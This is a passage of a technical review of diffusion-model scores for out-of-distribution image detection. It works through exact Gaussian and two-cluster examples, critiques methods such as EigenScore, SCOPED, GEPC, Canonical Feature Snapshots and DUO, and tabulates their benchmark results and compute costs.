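Shoushtari and colleagues also replaced the eigenvalues with the one-step denoising error at the same five timesteps. The error averaged 0.652, compared with 0.834 for EigenScore. They take this as evidence that the error collapses useful structure into a single number. The result also counts against their theoretical argument, which derives the rise in the eigenvalues from a rise in the error. If excess error were the source of the signal, measuring the error directly should work reasonably well.

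The three leading eigenvalues probably don't approximate the total error either, although the paper's derivation assumes they do when it drops the rest. In Manor and Michaeli's test on faces, the leading directions accounted for only about 0.8% of the squared error. The share is probably larger for 32×32 images, which have fewer dimensions, but three directions out of 3072 are still unlikely to account for most of the error.

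The comparison with denoising error replaces the model's predicted uncertainty with its actual error, and also replaces a few directions with all of them. The trace of the posterior covariance would separate the effects of these changes, because it measures predicted uncertainty over every direction. Hutchinson's estimator can estimate it with little compute. If the trace detected out-of-distribution inputs as well as the leading eigenvalues do, subspace iteration would be unnecessary. If it did as badly as the denoising error, the signal would have to lie in the leading directions.

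## The scores computed on two solvable examples

When a score fails on real images, the cause could be its formula or the trained network. Simple ID distributions help distinguish the two, because their ideal denoisers have exact formulas from which the scores can be calculated in a few steps. The Gaussian example covers inputs with too little or too much contrast, and the two-cluster example covers inputs between and beyond groups of ID data.

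### Gaussian data in 3072 dimensions

Suppose the ID data follow $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ with $d = 3072$, the size of a 32×32 colour image, and the detector adds noise with $\sigma = 1$. The noisy input $y = x + \varepsilon$ then has density $\mathcal{N}(0, 2I)$, which gives

$$\nabla\log p_\sigma(y) = -\frac{y}{2}, \qquad D(y) = \frac{y}{2}, \qquad \hat\varepsilon(y) = \frac{y}{2}.$$

The denoiser keeps half of the noisy input and treats the other half as noise.

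Let $r = \|x\|^2/d$ be the input's squared length per dimension. If zero stands for mid-grey, $r$ measures contrast. For ID inputs it averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.026. Halving the contrast of a typical input gives $r = 0.25$, and doubling it gives $r = 4$.

| Quantity (per dimension, except $T$) | Formula | $r=0.25$ | $r=1$ | $r=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | $\tfrac12\log 2\pi + r/2$ | 1.044 | 1.419 | 2.919 |
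| One-step reconstruction error | $(r+1)/4$ | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Energy of the predicted noise | $(r+1)/4$ | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Squared rate of change of the flow path | $r/2$ | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Squared curvature of the flow path | $r/8$ | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| SCOPED's $T$ | $(r+1)/2$ | 0.625 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Posterior variance | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sign-flip symmetry residual | $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

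The reconstruction error and the energy come from $x - D = (x-\varepsilon)/2$ and $\hat\varepsilon = (x+\varepsilon)/2$. Their average squares are equal because the product $x\cdot\varepsilon$ averages zero. At other noise levels the two values differ:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sigma^2(\sigma^2 r+1)}{(1+\sigma^2)^2}, \qquad \text{energy} = \frac{\sigma^2(r+\sigma^2)}{(1+\sigma^2)^2}.$$

Both still rise with $r$ at every noise level.

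Dynamics Energy, the squared change in the predicted noise between levels, depends more on which levels the detector compares. With a shared noise draw, the change from $\sigma = 1$ to $\sigma = 2$ contributes $0.09 + 0.01r$ per dimension, most of which comes from the added noise. Between $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 2$, the part that depends on $r$ cancels.

The probability-flow ODE has the solution $x(\sigma) = x_0\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$. Its squared rate of change is $r\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$ per dimension and its squared curvature is $r/(1+\sigma^2)^3$; the table gives both at $\sigma=1$. DiffPath uses "curvature" for the second derivative in $\sigma$, which here measures only a change of speed because the path is a straight line.

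For SCOPED, the squared norm of the score function is $\|y\|^2/4$ and the curvature of the log-density is $d/2$, so $T = \|y\|^2/(2d)$. $T$ has a standard deviation of about 0.026 over ID inputs. Barkley and colleagues analyze the same Gaussian case without the noising step, where $T$ is $r$. Adding noise moves the low-contrast value from 0.25 to 0.625 and the high-contrast value from 4 to 2.5, which makes both harder to distinguish from 1.

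### Low contrast and the one-sided test

A one-sided test on $T$ with a 5% false-alarm rate flags values above about 1.04. It flags the high-contrast input but accepts the low-contrast one, whose value of 0.625 is below practically every ID input's. The AUROC is essentially 1 for high-contrast inputs and 0 for low-contrast ones. The same reversal occurs with likelihood, reconstruction error, predicted-noise energy and both path statistics.

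A two-sided test flags both inputs, since one has a value of $T$ about 15 standard deviations below the ID average and the other about 59 above it. DiffPath and SCOPED can also flag values on either side, because they fit a density to ID values. DDPM-OOD and EigenScore add up standardised values and flag only high totals.

The density in this example is exact, so better training would not correct the reversed order. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) makes the same point about likelihood in general. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a model of real clothing images that gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested but never generated one.

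Changing an input's contrast can also defeat a two-sided test. Doubling the contrast of the $r=0.25$ input raises $r$ to 1, and every value in the table becomes typical. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) reports a similar result for photographs. Doubling the contrast of SVHN images made their likelihoods under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 coincide with those of CIFAR-10 images, so neither likelihood nor the typicality test could separate the two datasets.

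The two-sided test is so sensitive here because Gaussian log-densities concentrate tightly around their average. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) identifies such concentration results for only two classes of distribution: log-concave distributions, whose log-density never curves upwards, and stationary ergodic processes, which are roughly sequences whose long-run statistics stay constant. Real images may not belong to either class.

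### Typical length, atypical content

Two-sided tests on these quantities also fail when an OOD input has a typical length. For example, flipping the sign of every negative coordinate in an ID draw doesn't change its length, so its $r$ stays the same, but no ordinary draw has 3072 positive coordinates.

DiffPath-6D would detect this input, because it includes plain sums of the noise predictions as well as sums of their squares. The input's coordinates add up to about 2450, whereas the sums for ID inputs average zero with a standard deviation of 55. SCOPED's sign factor doesn't help, since it only turns $T\approx1$ into $T\approx-1$, and half of all ID inputs are also near −1.

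Even DiffPath-6D fails to detect an input with 1536 coordinates equal to 1 and 1536 equal to −1. The coordinates and their cubes each sum to 0 and their squares sum to 3072, exactly the ID averages, so all six statistics are as typical as possible. Adding the sum of fourth powers as a statistic would detect this input, because that sum is about 11 standard deviations too low, but other inputs would match the ID averages for that sum as well.

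*Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) uses the same Gaussian to argue for combining two statistics, typicality and the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters. When the only parameter is the Gaussian's mean, that gradient is $x$. It is zero at the origin, so a test for large gradients accepts the origin, while the typicality test flags it. For two draws from truncated normal distributions, the typicality test fails and the gradient test succeeds.

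### Scores that stay constant

For Gaussian ID data, the posterior covariance is the same for every input. At $\sigma=1$ every eigenvalue is 0.5, so EigenScore's three leading eigenvalues always sum to 1.5. Its standardisation step would therefore divide zero by zero.

The example also quantifies the flaw in Shoushtari and colleagues' argument. On low-contrast data, the denoising error falls from 0.5 to 0.3125 while the covariance stays the same. A denoiser built for $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.25I)$ would have an error of 0.2. The mismatch therefore adds 0.1125 to the error, but the low-contrast data are easier to denoise, which lowers it by 0.3.

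The symmetry residual is also constant. A symmetry test, such as the one in GEPC, transforms the noisy input, applies the score function, reverses the transformation and compares the result with the score at the original noisy input. For a sign flip, the ideal score function gives $-\nabla\log p_\sigma(-y) = \nabla\log p_\sigma(y)$, so the residual is zero for every input.

Rouzoumka and colleagues prove more generally that if a density is symmetric, its score function has the same symmetry everywhere, including far from the data. They also calculate the sign-flip residual for a Gaussian with a nonzero mean. It is positive but the same for every input, so it still cannot be used to tell inputs apart under one fixed model. In their third case, a two-dimensional Gaussian with unequal variances, the residual for a 90° rotation is proportional to the input's squared length, so low-contrast inputs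 would again get low values.

### Two clusters in one dimension

EigenScore needs data whose posterior covariance varies from place to place. The two-sheet example has this property. Keeping only the coordinate perpendicular to the sheets and setting $m=2$ leaves ID data at two points, −2 and +2, with equal probability. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (2023) studies the same kind of data, and *Nonequilibrium physics of generative diffusion models* (2024) gives formulas for clusters that have some width. With $\sigma = 1$, the denoiser and the posterior variance are

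$$D(y) = 2\tanh(2y), \qquad C(y) = 4\,\text{sech}^2(2y).$$

The function $\text{sech}$ equals 1 at zero and falls towards 0 on both sides.

Consider an input between the clusters at $x=0$, an ID input at $x=2$ and an input beyond the clusters at $x=5$. The table gives the posterior variance when the noisy input lies exactly at each of these points, for three noise levels:

| Noise level | $x=0$ | $x=2$ (ID) | $x=5$ |
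|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma=1$ | 4 | 0.0054 | 0.00000003 |
| $\sigma=2$ | 4 | 1.68 | 0.11 |
| $\sigma=10$ | 4 | 3.99 | 3.96 |

The variance falls with distance from zero at every noise level, so a one-sided test for high variance can flag the input between the clusters but never the one beyond them. Under heavy noise, all three values approach 4, the variance of the ID data.

A detector adds random noise, so its average values differ from those at the exact points. The next table gives averages over the noise at $\sigma=1$. As before, the reconstruction error is the posterior variance plus the surprise.

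| Average over the noise | $x=0$ | $x=2$ (ID) | $x=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 2.54 | 0.27 | 9.00 |
| Posterior variance | 1.46 | 0.27 | 0.00007 |
| Surprise | 1.08 | 0.00 | 9.00 |
| Energy of the predicted noise | 0.62 | 0.73 | 10.00 |
| Curvature of the log-density | −0.46 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

At this noise level, reconstruction error and the negative log-likelihood of the blurred density both rank the two OOD inputs above the ID input. The negative log-likelihood is 1.61 at the ID input $x=2$, 2.92 at $x=0$ and 6.11 at $x=5$. Likelihood therefore works on the two clusters, although it fails on low-contrast Gaussian inputs.

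The energy of the predicted noise is slightly lower at $x=0$ than for ID inputs, because the pulls from the two clusters partly cancel. Without added noise they cancel completely, so the flow path stays at $x=0$ and both of its path statistics are zero. Tests that flag only high energy or high path statistics would therefore accept this input as ID.

### Negative curvature

At $\sigma=1$ the curvature of the log-density is $\kappa(y) = 1 - 4\,\text{sech}^2(2y)$. It equals −3 at the midpoint, where the log-density has a local minimum, and crosses zero at $y\approx\pm0.66$, where SCOPED's ratio $T$ also changes sign. About 49% of the noisy copies of the midpoint have negative curvature, compared with 9% of the noisy ID inputs.

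SCOPED's sign factor gives mirror-image points different values here. The uncorrected ratio is −0.32 at both $y=0.3$ and $y=-0.3$, but the factor changes it to 0.32 at $y=-0.3$.

A single coordinate gives very noisy values, but an image has thousands of coordinates. Suppose each of 3072 values in an ID image is independently −2 or +2, like a random pattern of black and white, and the OOD input is uniformly grey. Without the sign factor, $T$ is close to 1 for ID images and −1.36 for the grey one, so a density fitted to ID values easily separates them. The energies of 0.62 and 0.73 per dimension would also hardly overlap, but a one-sided test would still rank them in the wrong order.

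On the same images, the leading eigenvalues lose information that the trace keeps. Noise brings a few of the ID image's 3072 values almost exactly to mid-grey, where the posterior variance reaches its maximum of 4. The three leading eigenvalues therefore add up to about 11.997 for an ID image and 12.000 for the grey one. An exact calculation could detect this difference, but numerical error would probably hide it. The trace, by contrast, is 0.27 per dimension for the ID image and 1.46 for the grey one. Real images have strongly correlated pixels, so their leading eigenvalues may be more informative.

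### What changes with a trained network

These values describe an ideal denoiser, and a trained network may behave differently on inputs unlike its training data. In the Gaussian example, nearly all noisy training inputs have a length within a few units of 78. The noisy low-contrast input has a length of about 62 and the high-contrast one about 124, so training provides almost no examples at either length.

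*Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the learned score function in such regions as an extrapolation, and *Geometry over Density* calls it unreliable on OOD inputs. According to the membership-inference paper, the learned score function between clusters is erratic at very low noise, but points coherently towards the clusters once moderate noise makes them overlap. In the two-cluster example, about 6% of noisy training inputs fall within 0.5 of the midpoint at $\sigma=1$, and essentially none do at $\sigma=0.25$.

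Some detectors may depend on these errors. When the ID data are exactly symmetric, a symmetry test gives a signal only if the network breaks the symmetry, which Rouzoumka and colleagues expect to happen away from the training data. EigenScore could also detect unusual contrast in the Gaussian example if the network's Jacobian changed at unfamiliar lengths, but its eigenvalues would not necessarily rise. Such a detector might work with one network and fail with another that denoises ID data equally well. Training several networks on these two distributions and comparing their scores with the exact values would show how much of the signal comes from network error.

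## Symmetry tests and scores read from internal features

Most of the scores described so far tend to rank plain images below detailed ones, often regardless of the model's training data. Three methods from 2026 measure something else. GEPC (Group-Equivariant Posterior Consistency, February) flips or rotates an image and checks whether the network's output flips or rotates with it. Canonical Feature Snapshots (May) and DUO (November) use the network's internal activations, before the final layers reduce them to a noise prediction.

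### GEPC's symmetry residual

If mirror images of photographs are as probable as the photographs themselves, mirroring the input of the score function mirrors its output. GEPC measures departures from this rule. Let $s$ be the learned score function and $P_g$ a transformation that rearranges pixels. The residual is

$$R(x_\sigma,g) = \big\|P_g^{-1}s(P_g x_\sigma,\sigma) - s(x_\sigma,\sigma)\big\|^2 .$$

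Rouzoumka and colleagues use seven transformations: the identity (whose residual is always zero), a horizontal and a vertical flip, rotations by 90° and 180°, and one-pixel shifts in two directions that wrap around the edges. The detector works as follows:

1. From four candidate noise levels, keep the two at which the residual varies least across ID images relative to its mean.
2. Add noise to the test image at both levels. Run the network on the noised image and on each transformed copy.
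3. Average the squared differences over pixels and transformations, and divide by the average squared size of $s$. This gives a relative disagreement.
4. Fit a KDE to the ID values at each level, and combine the test image's negative log-densities, with more weight on the steadier level.

### What the bounds prove

Rouzoumka and colleagues bound the average residual on any test distribution $p$. Let $s_p$ be the ideal score function for $p$. Let $B$ be the average residual of $s_p$ itself, which is zero if $p$ is symmetric, and let $B_e$ be the average residual of the error $s - s_p$. Their proof gives

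$$\big(\sqrt{B}-\sqrt{B_e}\big)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[R] \;\le\; 2B + 2B_e .$$

(The printed definition of $B_e$ omits the step that transforms the error back, but the proof depends on it.) For a model trained on symmetric ID data, both terms on the right are small, so ID inputs get low residuals. The paper uses the lower bound to argue that asymmetric OOD data get high residuals.

If the learned score function is exactly symmetric, its residual is zero everywhere, as in the Gaussian example of the previous section, and the second half of the argument fails. The error $s - s_p$ has the same asymmetry as $s_p$ with the opposite sign, so $B_e = B$ and the lower bound is zero, however asymmetric the OOD data are. Any signal must come from asymmetries the network learned from its training data or from its mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

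The paper's motivating example, a Gaussian whose mean moves from zero to $\mu$, hides this problem because it gives each Gaussian its own score function. The residual, averaged over the identity and a sign flip, then rises from zero to $2\|\mu\|^2/\sigma^4$, while the expected squared norm of the score stays the same. A detector with one network would apply the centred Gaussian's score function to both, so the expected squared norm would rise with the shift while the residual stayed at zero.

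A second lower bound, for source-trained models, is wrong. It assumes that $s$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that its inward pull grows by at least $m$ per unit of distance from the source data. Under these assumptions, the residual at distance $\Delta$ is supposed to be at least $((m-L)\Delta-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the root-mean-square disagreement at the nearest point of the source data. But $m$ cannot exceed $L$, so the proof squares a quantity that is never positive, which does not preserve the inequality. A two-dimensional Gaussian with variances 1 and ¼ is a counterexample. Its score function is $-(x_1, 4x_2)$, so $m=1$ and $L=4$. The formula gives a residual of at least $9\Delta^2$ at distance $\Delta$ from the mean, but the true residual under a sign flip is zero everywhere.

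### Faces have the largest residuals

The image experiments use one model trained on CelebA faces. In the table, the middle column uses the residual directly as a one-sided score, and the last column adds the KDE.

| ID against OOD | Residual alone | With KDE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.136 | 0.840 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.538 | 0.556 |
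| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.911 | 0.879 |
| SVHN against CelebA | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-100 | 0.918 | 0.894 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-10 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA against CIFAR-100 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

GEPC's premise is that the score function transforms consistently on ID images and inconsistently on OOD ones. This order is almost perfectly reversed in the last three rows, the only ones in which the ID data are the model's own training data. In those rows, nearly every face (ID) has a larger residual than nearly every OOD image.

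A likely reason is that faces have a right way up. A network trained on upright faces can restore an eye or a mouth partly hidden by noise, but it should do worse when the face is upside down. It has learned no such orientation for frogs or house numbers. If so, the residual measures how much orientation-specific knowledge the network applies to an image. This is useful for detection, but it means the residual rises on familiar inputs. Rouzoumka and colleagues report that no single transformation dominates, which fits this explanation less well, since a horizontal flip leaves a face upright. They plot the breakdown by transformation for a dataset pair without faces, so a breakdown for CelebA would be a good test of the explanation.

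The KDE makes the method work in both directions. GEPC's published average over the nine pairs is 0.908, compared with 0.918 for DiffPath. The five pairs that contain CelebA raise GEPC's average. On the other four, GEPC averages 0.793 and DiffPath 0.848. A variant that compares only the directions of the two vectors scored 0.584 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.839 for the standard residual, so on that pair the detector seems to depend partly on vector sizes, although GEPC was meant to avoid relying on them.

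### Ships on radar images

Open sea suits the symmetry assumption better than faces do, because radar reflections from waves look much the same after a flip or a small shift. Rouzoumka and colleagues applied a model trained on LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, to 256×256 radar patches without further training. Patches of empty sea were the ID set, and patches with a ship or its wake were OOD. Before it is averaged over pixels, the residual forms a map that, in the published examples, is low over the sea and high on the ships.

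The numbers are harder to trust. For ships from HRSID, the dataset that also supplied the sea patches, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.853 and a false-alarm rate of zero when the detector finds 95% of the ships. These cannot both be right, because the second result implies an AUROC of at least 0.95. For ships from another dataset, SSDD, the AUROC is 1.000, but the detector may be responding to differences in image processing between the datasets as well as to the ships. The table includes no competing method. A brightness threshold would have been an informative baseline, since ships are bright on radar.

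### Canonical Feature Snapshots

Every score so far that uses only a diffusion model reads its output, which has to be a noise prediction or something equivalent. The layers before it may contain information about the image that the output doesn't need. Most image diffusion models are U-Nets, in which an encoder compresses the image into coarser and coarser grids of features and a decoder expands them again. With Canonical Feature Snapshots (CFS), Rouzoumka and colleagues record these features during a single forward pass:

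1. Add a small amount of noise to the image and run the frozen network once.
2. Record the output of one deep encoder block and one late decoder block. Each output is a stack of channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers.
3. Replace each channel by the mean and standard deviation of its grid, which gives a list $z_1,\dots,z_D$ for each block.
4. Compare the list with the ID means $\mu_j$ and variances $v_j$:

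$$S(x) = \frac1D\sum_{j=1}^{D}\frac{(z_j-\mu_j)^2}{v_j}.$$

5. Average the two blocks' scores.

This diagonal distance ignores correlations between features, so it needs only two stored numbers per feature.

The choice of blocks uses ID data alone. For each candidate, Rouzoumka and colleagues add noise to the same ID images several times and compute

$$\frac{\text{variance of the features between images}}{\text{variance between noisy copies of one image}} .$$

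Within the deep encoder and the late decoder, the selection rule favours blocks with a high ratio, whose features distinguish images but change little with the noise. A high ratio doesn't guarantee good detection, since a block that recorded only an image's brightness would also have one. In practice, the selected pair of blocks averaged 0.886, close to the 0.895 of the best pair found with OOD data. Low noise also helps, because the variance between noisy copies is roughly proportional to the variance of the added noise.

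The accompanying theory assumes that OOD features have a different mean from ID features but the same covariance. The average of $S$ is then 1 on ID data and higher on OOD data. Without the second assumption, the OOD average is

$$\frac1D\sum_j\frac{\delta_j^2+v_j'}{v_j},$$

where $\delta_j$ is the shift in the mean and $v_j'$ the OOD variance. OOD features with the same mean and half the variance would average 0.5 and pass a one-sided test, just as low-contrast images do in the Gaussian example. CFS therefore depends on the means shifting enough to outweigh any fall in variance.

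In a controlled comparison over twelve pairs, CFS averaged 0.887 with one type of diffusion model and 0.916 with another, ahead of the four output-based detectors. The decoder block alone did about as well, with 0.886 and 0.919. Rouzoumka and colleagues prove that adding the encoder block can never reduce the separation if the distance uses the full covariance. With an average of two diagonal distances, an extra block can dilute the signal, as it did slightly for the second type of model.

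CFS needs access to the network's internals, and a block that works in one architecture has no exact counterpart in another. Rouzoumka and colleagues also say that varied ID sets such as CIFAR-10 remain difficult. A single mean and variance per feature describe such data poorly, because an OOD image can fall between clusters of ID features.

### DUO's algorithm

CFS uses the values of internal features, while DUO uses how strongly they react to small changes in the input. It combines this sensitivity with the pixel reconstruction error, and it needs a model trained on the ID data. Let $\phi$ be the activations of one decoder block. *DUO* gives the following procedure for 32×32 images:

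1. Add noise to the input to get $y$, and draw 32 random directions $v_j$ of unit length.
2. Measure the response to a small step each way along every direction, with $\delta = 0.1$:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi(y+\delta v_j)-\phi(y-\delta v_j)}{2\delta}.$$

3. Form the 32×32 matrix of products $r_i\cdot r_j$ and add up its three largest eigenvalues.
4. Do this at three noise levels, standardise each result with ID statistics, and combine them into a sensitivity score $z_J$.
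5. Standardise and add up the one-step pixel errors at five noise levels to get a reconstruction score $z_R$.
6. Return $S = \gamma z_R + (1-\gamma)z_J$, where a high value means OOD.

The sum of all 32 eigenvalues would estimate the total sensitivity across all input directions. Using only the top three makes the score also depend on how concentrated the responses are. Replacing the top three with the full sum lowered the average AUROC from 0.897 to 0.862. In a separate measurement on the CIFAR-10 model, responses were concentrated in fewer directions for OOD images than for ID images, which would explain the drop.

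The settings come from ID data, with rotated and upside-down ID images standing in for OOD images. DUO picks the decoder block whose sensitivity best separates these from the originals. Like GEPC, it then keeps the noise levels at which the score is steadiest. The weight follows from the standardised shifts $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_J$ that the rotated images cause in the two scores, and from the correlation $\rho$ between the scores on ID data:

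$$\gamma = \frac{\Delta_R-\rho\Delta_J}{(1-\rho)(\Delta_R+\Delta_J)} .$$

For CIFAR-10, $\Delta_R = 0.439$, $\Delta_J = 2.629$ and $\rho = -0.096$, so reconstruction gets a weight of 0.206. For CelebA, its weight is 0.507. DUO uses the formula only when the resulting weight is between 0 and 1 and the stand-ins are separable enough. Otherwise, it uses only the score with the larger shift.

Rotated images are a sensible stand-in for OOD inputs when the ID data are photographs, which have a right way up. Microscope slides and satellite images often do not, so they are still ID when rotated. For such data, rotation would give this selection rule almost no signal, and another kind of distortion would have to replace it.

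### Why two scores can cover each other's failures

The two-cluster example shows what the combination can achieve. The ID data are again at −2 and +2, now with $\sigma = 2$. Posterior variance measures sensitivity here because it is proportional to the slope of the ideal denoiser. The values are averages over the noise.

| | Between the clusters, $x=0$ | ID, $x=2$ | Beyond the clusters, $x=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
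| Reconstruction error | 1.58 | 1.80 | 9.89 |
| Posterior variance | 2.42 | 1.80 | 0.40 |

Error and variance each rank one of the OOD inputs below the ID input, but error plus $k$ times variance ranks both above it for any $k$ between about 0.35 and 5.8.

This argument would justify measuring sensitivity at the output, as EigenScore in effect does. *DUO* gives a theoretical example in which it is better to measure sensitivity at an internal feature. In the example, one feature is the probability that the input came from a particular sheet, and the output multiplies this probability by the distance between the sheets. If that distance is small, the response no longer appears in the output's three largest eigenvalues but still appears in the feature's. The result depends on how the network scales its features, so the example shows only that this can happen.

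The measurements on trained networks are more persuasive. At timestep 100, SVHN images raised the sensitivity of intermediate blocks above the ID average, while the output's sensitivity stayed about the same or fell. This is consistent with EigenScore's weak results when SVHN is the OOD set.

### DUO's results

| ID against OOD | Reconstruction only | Sensitivity only | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.148 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
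| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 against CelebA | 0.827 | 0.800 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.122 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.633 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 against CelebA | 0.697 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| CelebA against SVHN | 0.558 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Average over twelve pairs | 0.704 | 0.856 | 0.897 |

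The average of 0.897 is about 6 points above EigenScore's 0.838, the best baseline in the same table. Two-thirds of that gain comes from the three pairs with SVHN as the OOD set. Sensitivity alone beats EigenScore's average. Adding reconstruction helps most when SVHN is the ID set, but hurts performance on CIFAR-100 against SVHN.

On near-OOD data, DUO averages 0.835 over four pairs and EigenScore averages 0.794. The two separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 about equally well in either direction, and almost all of DUO's lead comes from TinyImageNet, where image sharpness may help. Shoushtari and colleagues had published higher TinyImageNet results for EigenScore, which would raise its average to 0.846. Shoushtari co-wrote both papers, so a faulty rerun is unlikely to explain the difference. The *DUO* comparison uses default settings throughout, whereas the earlier figures may have come from timesteps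 tuned on OOD examples.

At higher resolution, with a model of 256×256 human faces, DUO scored 0.999 against both animal faces and microscope images. GEPC, which had the next-best average, scored 0.818 and 0.834. With ImageNet at 64×64 as the ID set, DUO scored 0.952 against SVHN and 0.813 against Textures, averaging 0.882, compared with 0.732 for EigenScore. DUO is also nearly perfect on CelebA, but aligned faces are a narrow ID set. With the much more varied CIFAR-100 as the ID set, DUO averages only 0.680 over the three pairs in the main benchmark.

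A diagnostic version chose the block and noise levels using one OOD dataset, usually CelebA, and averaged 0.920. *DUO* presents this as evidence that better selection could improve the unsupervised detector. However, the improvement comes entirely from pairs where CelebA is also the OOD test set, such as CIFAR-100 against CelebA, which rose from 0.544 to 0.769. The other pairs got slightly worse on average. Knowing the OOD data helps, as it did for EigenScore, but the experiment doesn't show that a better rule based on ID data exists.

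### Near-chance results in planning

The planning study applies DUO to Diffuser, a diffusion model that generates sequences of robot movements, using the D4RL recordings from the SCOPED experiments. Rotation does not apply to these data, so the study uses sequences with added noise, shuffled timesteps or reversed time as stand-ins. DUO detects random behaviour almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.997. With medium-replay recordings as the ID set and medium behaviour as OOD, its AUROCs are only 0.513, 0.579 and 0.516 on the three robots.

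The medium-replay recordings include much behaviour like the medium policy's, so these low values are not necessarily failures. In the opposite direction, the AUROCs are 0.869, 0.991 and 0.940. The result for expert behaviour on Walker2d, the two-legged robot, is a clearer sign of weakness. With medium-replay as the ID set, the AUROC is only 0.882, although the replay recordings should contain little expert behaviour.

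### Likelihood on encoder features

If internal features improve detection so much, the trouble with likelihood may have been the pixels. A density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. Under an invertible change of coordinates $z = f(x)$,

$$\log p_Z(z) = \log p_X(x) - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right| ,$$

and since the last term varies from input to input, the ranking can change completely. The best test between two known distributions ranks inputs by the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density. Likelihood gives the same ranking only if the OOD density is constant. In pixel space that describes random static, which no one is trying to detect. Among an encoder's features, a roughly even spread of unfamiliar content is a more reasonable assumption.

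*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* tests this idea by training a diffusion model on the features of pretrained encoders and computing their likelihood with the probability-flow ODE. It finds that likelihood computed on these features is competitive with leading detectors. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) test the same idea in *Probability density from latent diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, using features from ResNet-18, a standard image classifier.

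Simpler evidence comes from distances on encoder features. The negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian is

$$\tfrac12(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) + \text{constant},$$

so ranking inputs by covariance-scaled distance is the same as ranking them by likelihood under a fitted Gaussian. This is the distance that separated the benchmark pairs so well on DINOv3 features. CFS's distance for each block is also a Gaussian likelihood, with the correlations set to zero. One-sided likelihood can therefore work very well on these benchmarks with good features. The Gaussian results also leave a diffusion model little room to improve on a mean and a covariance.

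Reconstruction error can also be measured in feature space. In 2024, Yang, Cheng and colleagues introduced diffusion-based layer-wise semantic reconstruction (DLSR), which adds noise to features from several layers of an encoder and trains a diffusion model to restore them. A large error marks an input as OOD. *DUO* divides the error into difficulty and mismatch, and this division holds in any coordinates, so OOD inputs with unusually uniform features could still get low errors. Rouzoumka and colleagues call DLSR the closest earlier method to CFS, which needs no extra trained module.

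Good features are not available for every kind of data. An encoder discards information that was irrelevant to its training, and a density model fitted to the encoder's features cannot detect differences that depend on that information. For example, the protein–ligand detectors based on encoder features worked well for some protein families and poorly for others.

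## What each score costs to compute

Most of these scores run the same network several times, so the simplest measure of compute is the number of runs per input. A forward pass (F) takes a noised image and a noise level and returns a noise prediction. A Jacobian-vector product (J) measures how that prediction changes when the input moves slightly in a chosen direction. Barkley and colleagues count 1J as about 1F, but note that the true ratio depends on the network, software and batch size.

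These counts exclude work outside the diffusion model, such as the LPIPS comparisons in reconstruction methods. They also give every pass the same weight, regardless of network size.

### Passes per input

The delays in this table come from *DUO*, which timed six detectors on one image at a time with a single NVIDIA A100 GPU. The third column gives the number of passes that must run one after another, even with more hardware.

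| Score | Cost per input | Longest chain | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000F | 1,000 | 190.85 s |
| EigenScore | 7,000F | about 12 | 9.48 s |
| Likelihood (variational bound) | 1,000F | 1 | – |
| DDPM-OOD | 350F to 364F | one reverse run | 3.62 s |
| DUO | 197F | 1 | 0.28 s |
| GEPC | 8F to 16F | 1 | 0.15 s |
| DiffPath | 10F | 10 | 0.29 s |
| MSMA | 10F | 1 | – |
| UFCOD | 10F | 1 | – |
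| SCOPED | 2F + 2J | 1F + 1J | – |
| Canonical Feature Snapshots (CFS) | 1F | 1 | – |

LMD's count matches ten attempts of 1,000 denoising steps each. The likelihood figure is for the variational bound, whose terms at the 1,000 noise levels can be computed independently. Computing likelihood with the probability-flow ODE would require sequential steps and estimating a Jacobian trace at each one.

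DDPM-OOD's count of 350 passes looks too low for the original detector, which makes 100 reconstructions, because each reconstruction would get only 3.5 passes on average. If each noised copy instead started at its own level and stepped down through the rest of the same 100 levels, the total would be $1+2+\dots+100 = 5050$ passes. The published counts therefore probably describe a lighter version with fewer reconstructions or coarser steps.

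Rouzoumka and colleagues count 8F for GEPC, while *DUO* counts 16. The difference would be explained if the first figure covers one noise level and the second covers two, with seven passes for the transformed copies and a separate pass for the untransformed image at each level. The seven transformations already include the identity, so reusing its output would reduce the 16 passes to 14.

DUO makes two passes for each of 32 directions at each of three noise levels, then one reconstruction pass at each of five levels, for a total of $2\times32\times3+5 = 197$ passes. UFCOD makes one pass at each of ten levels.

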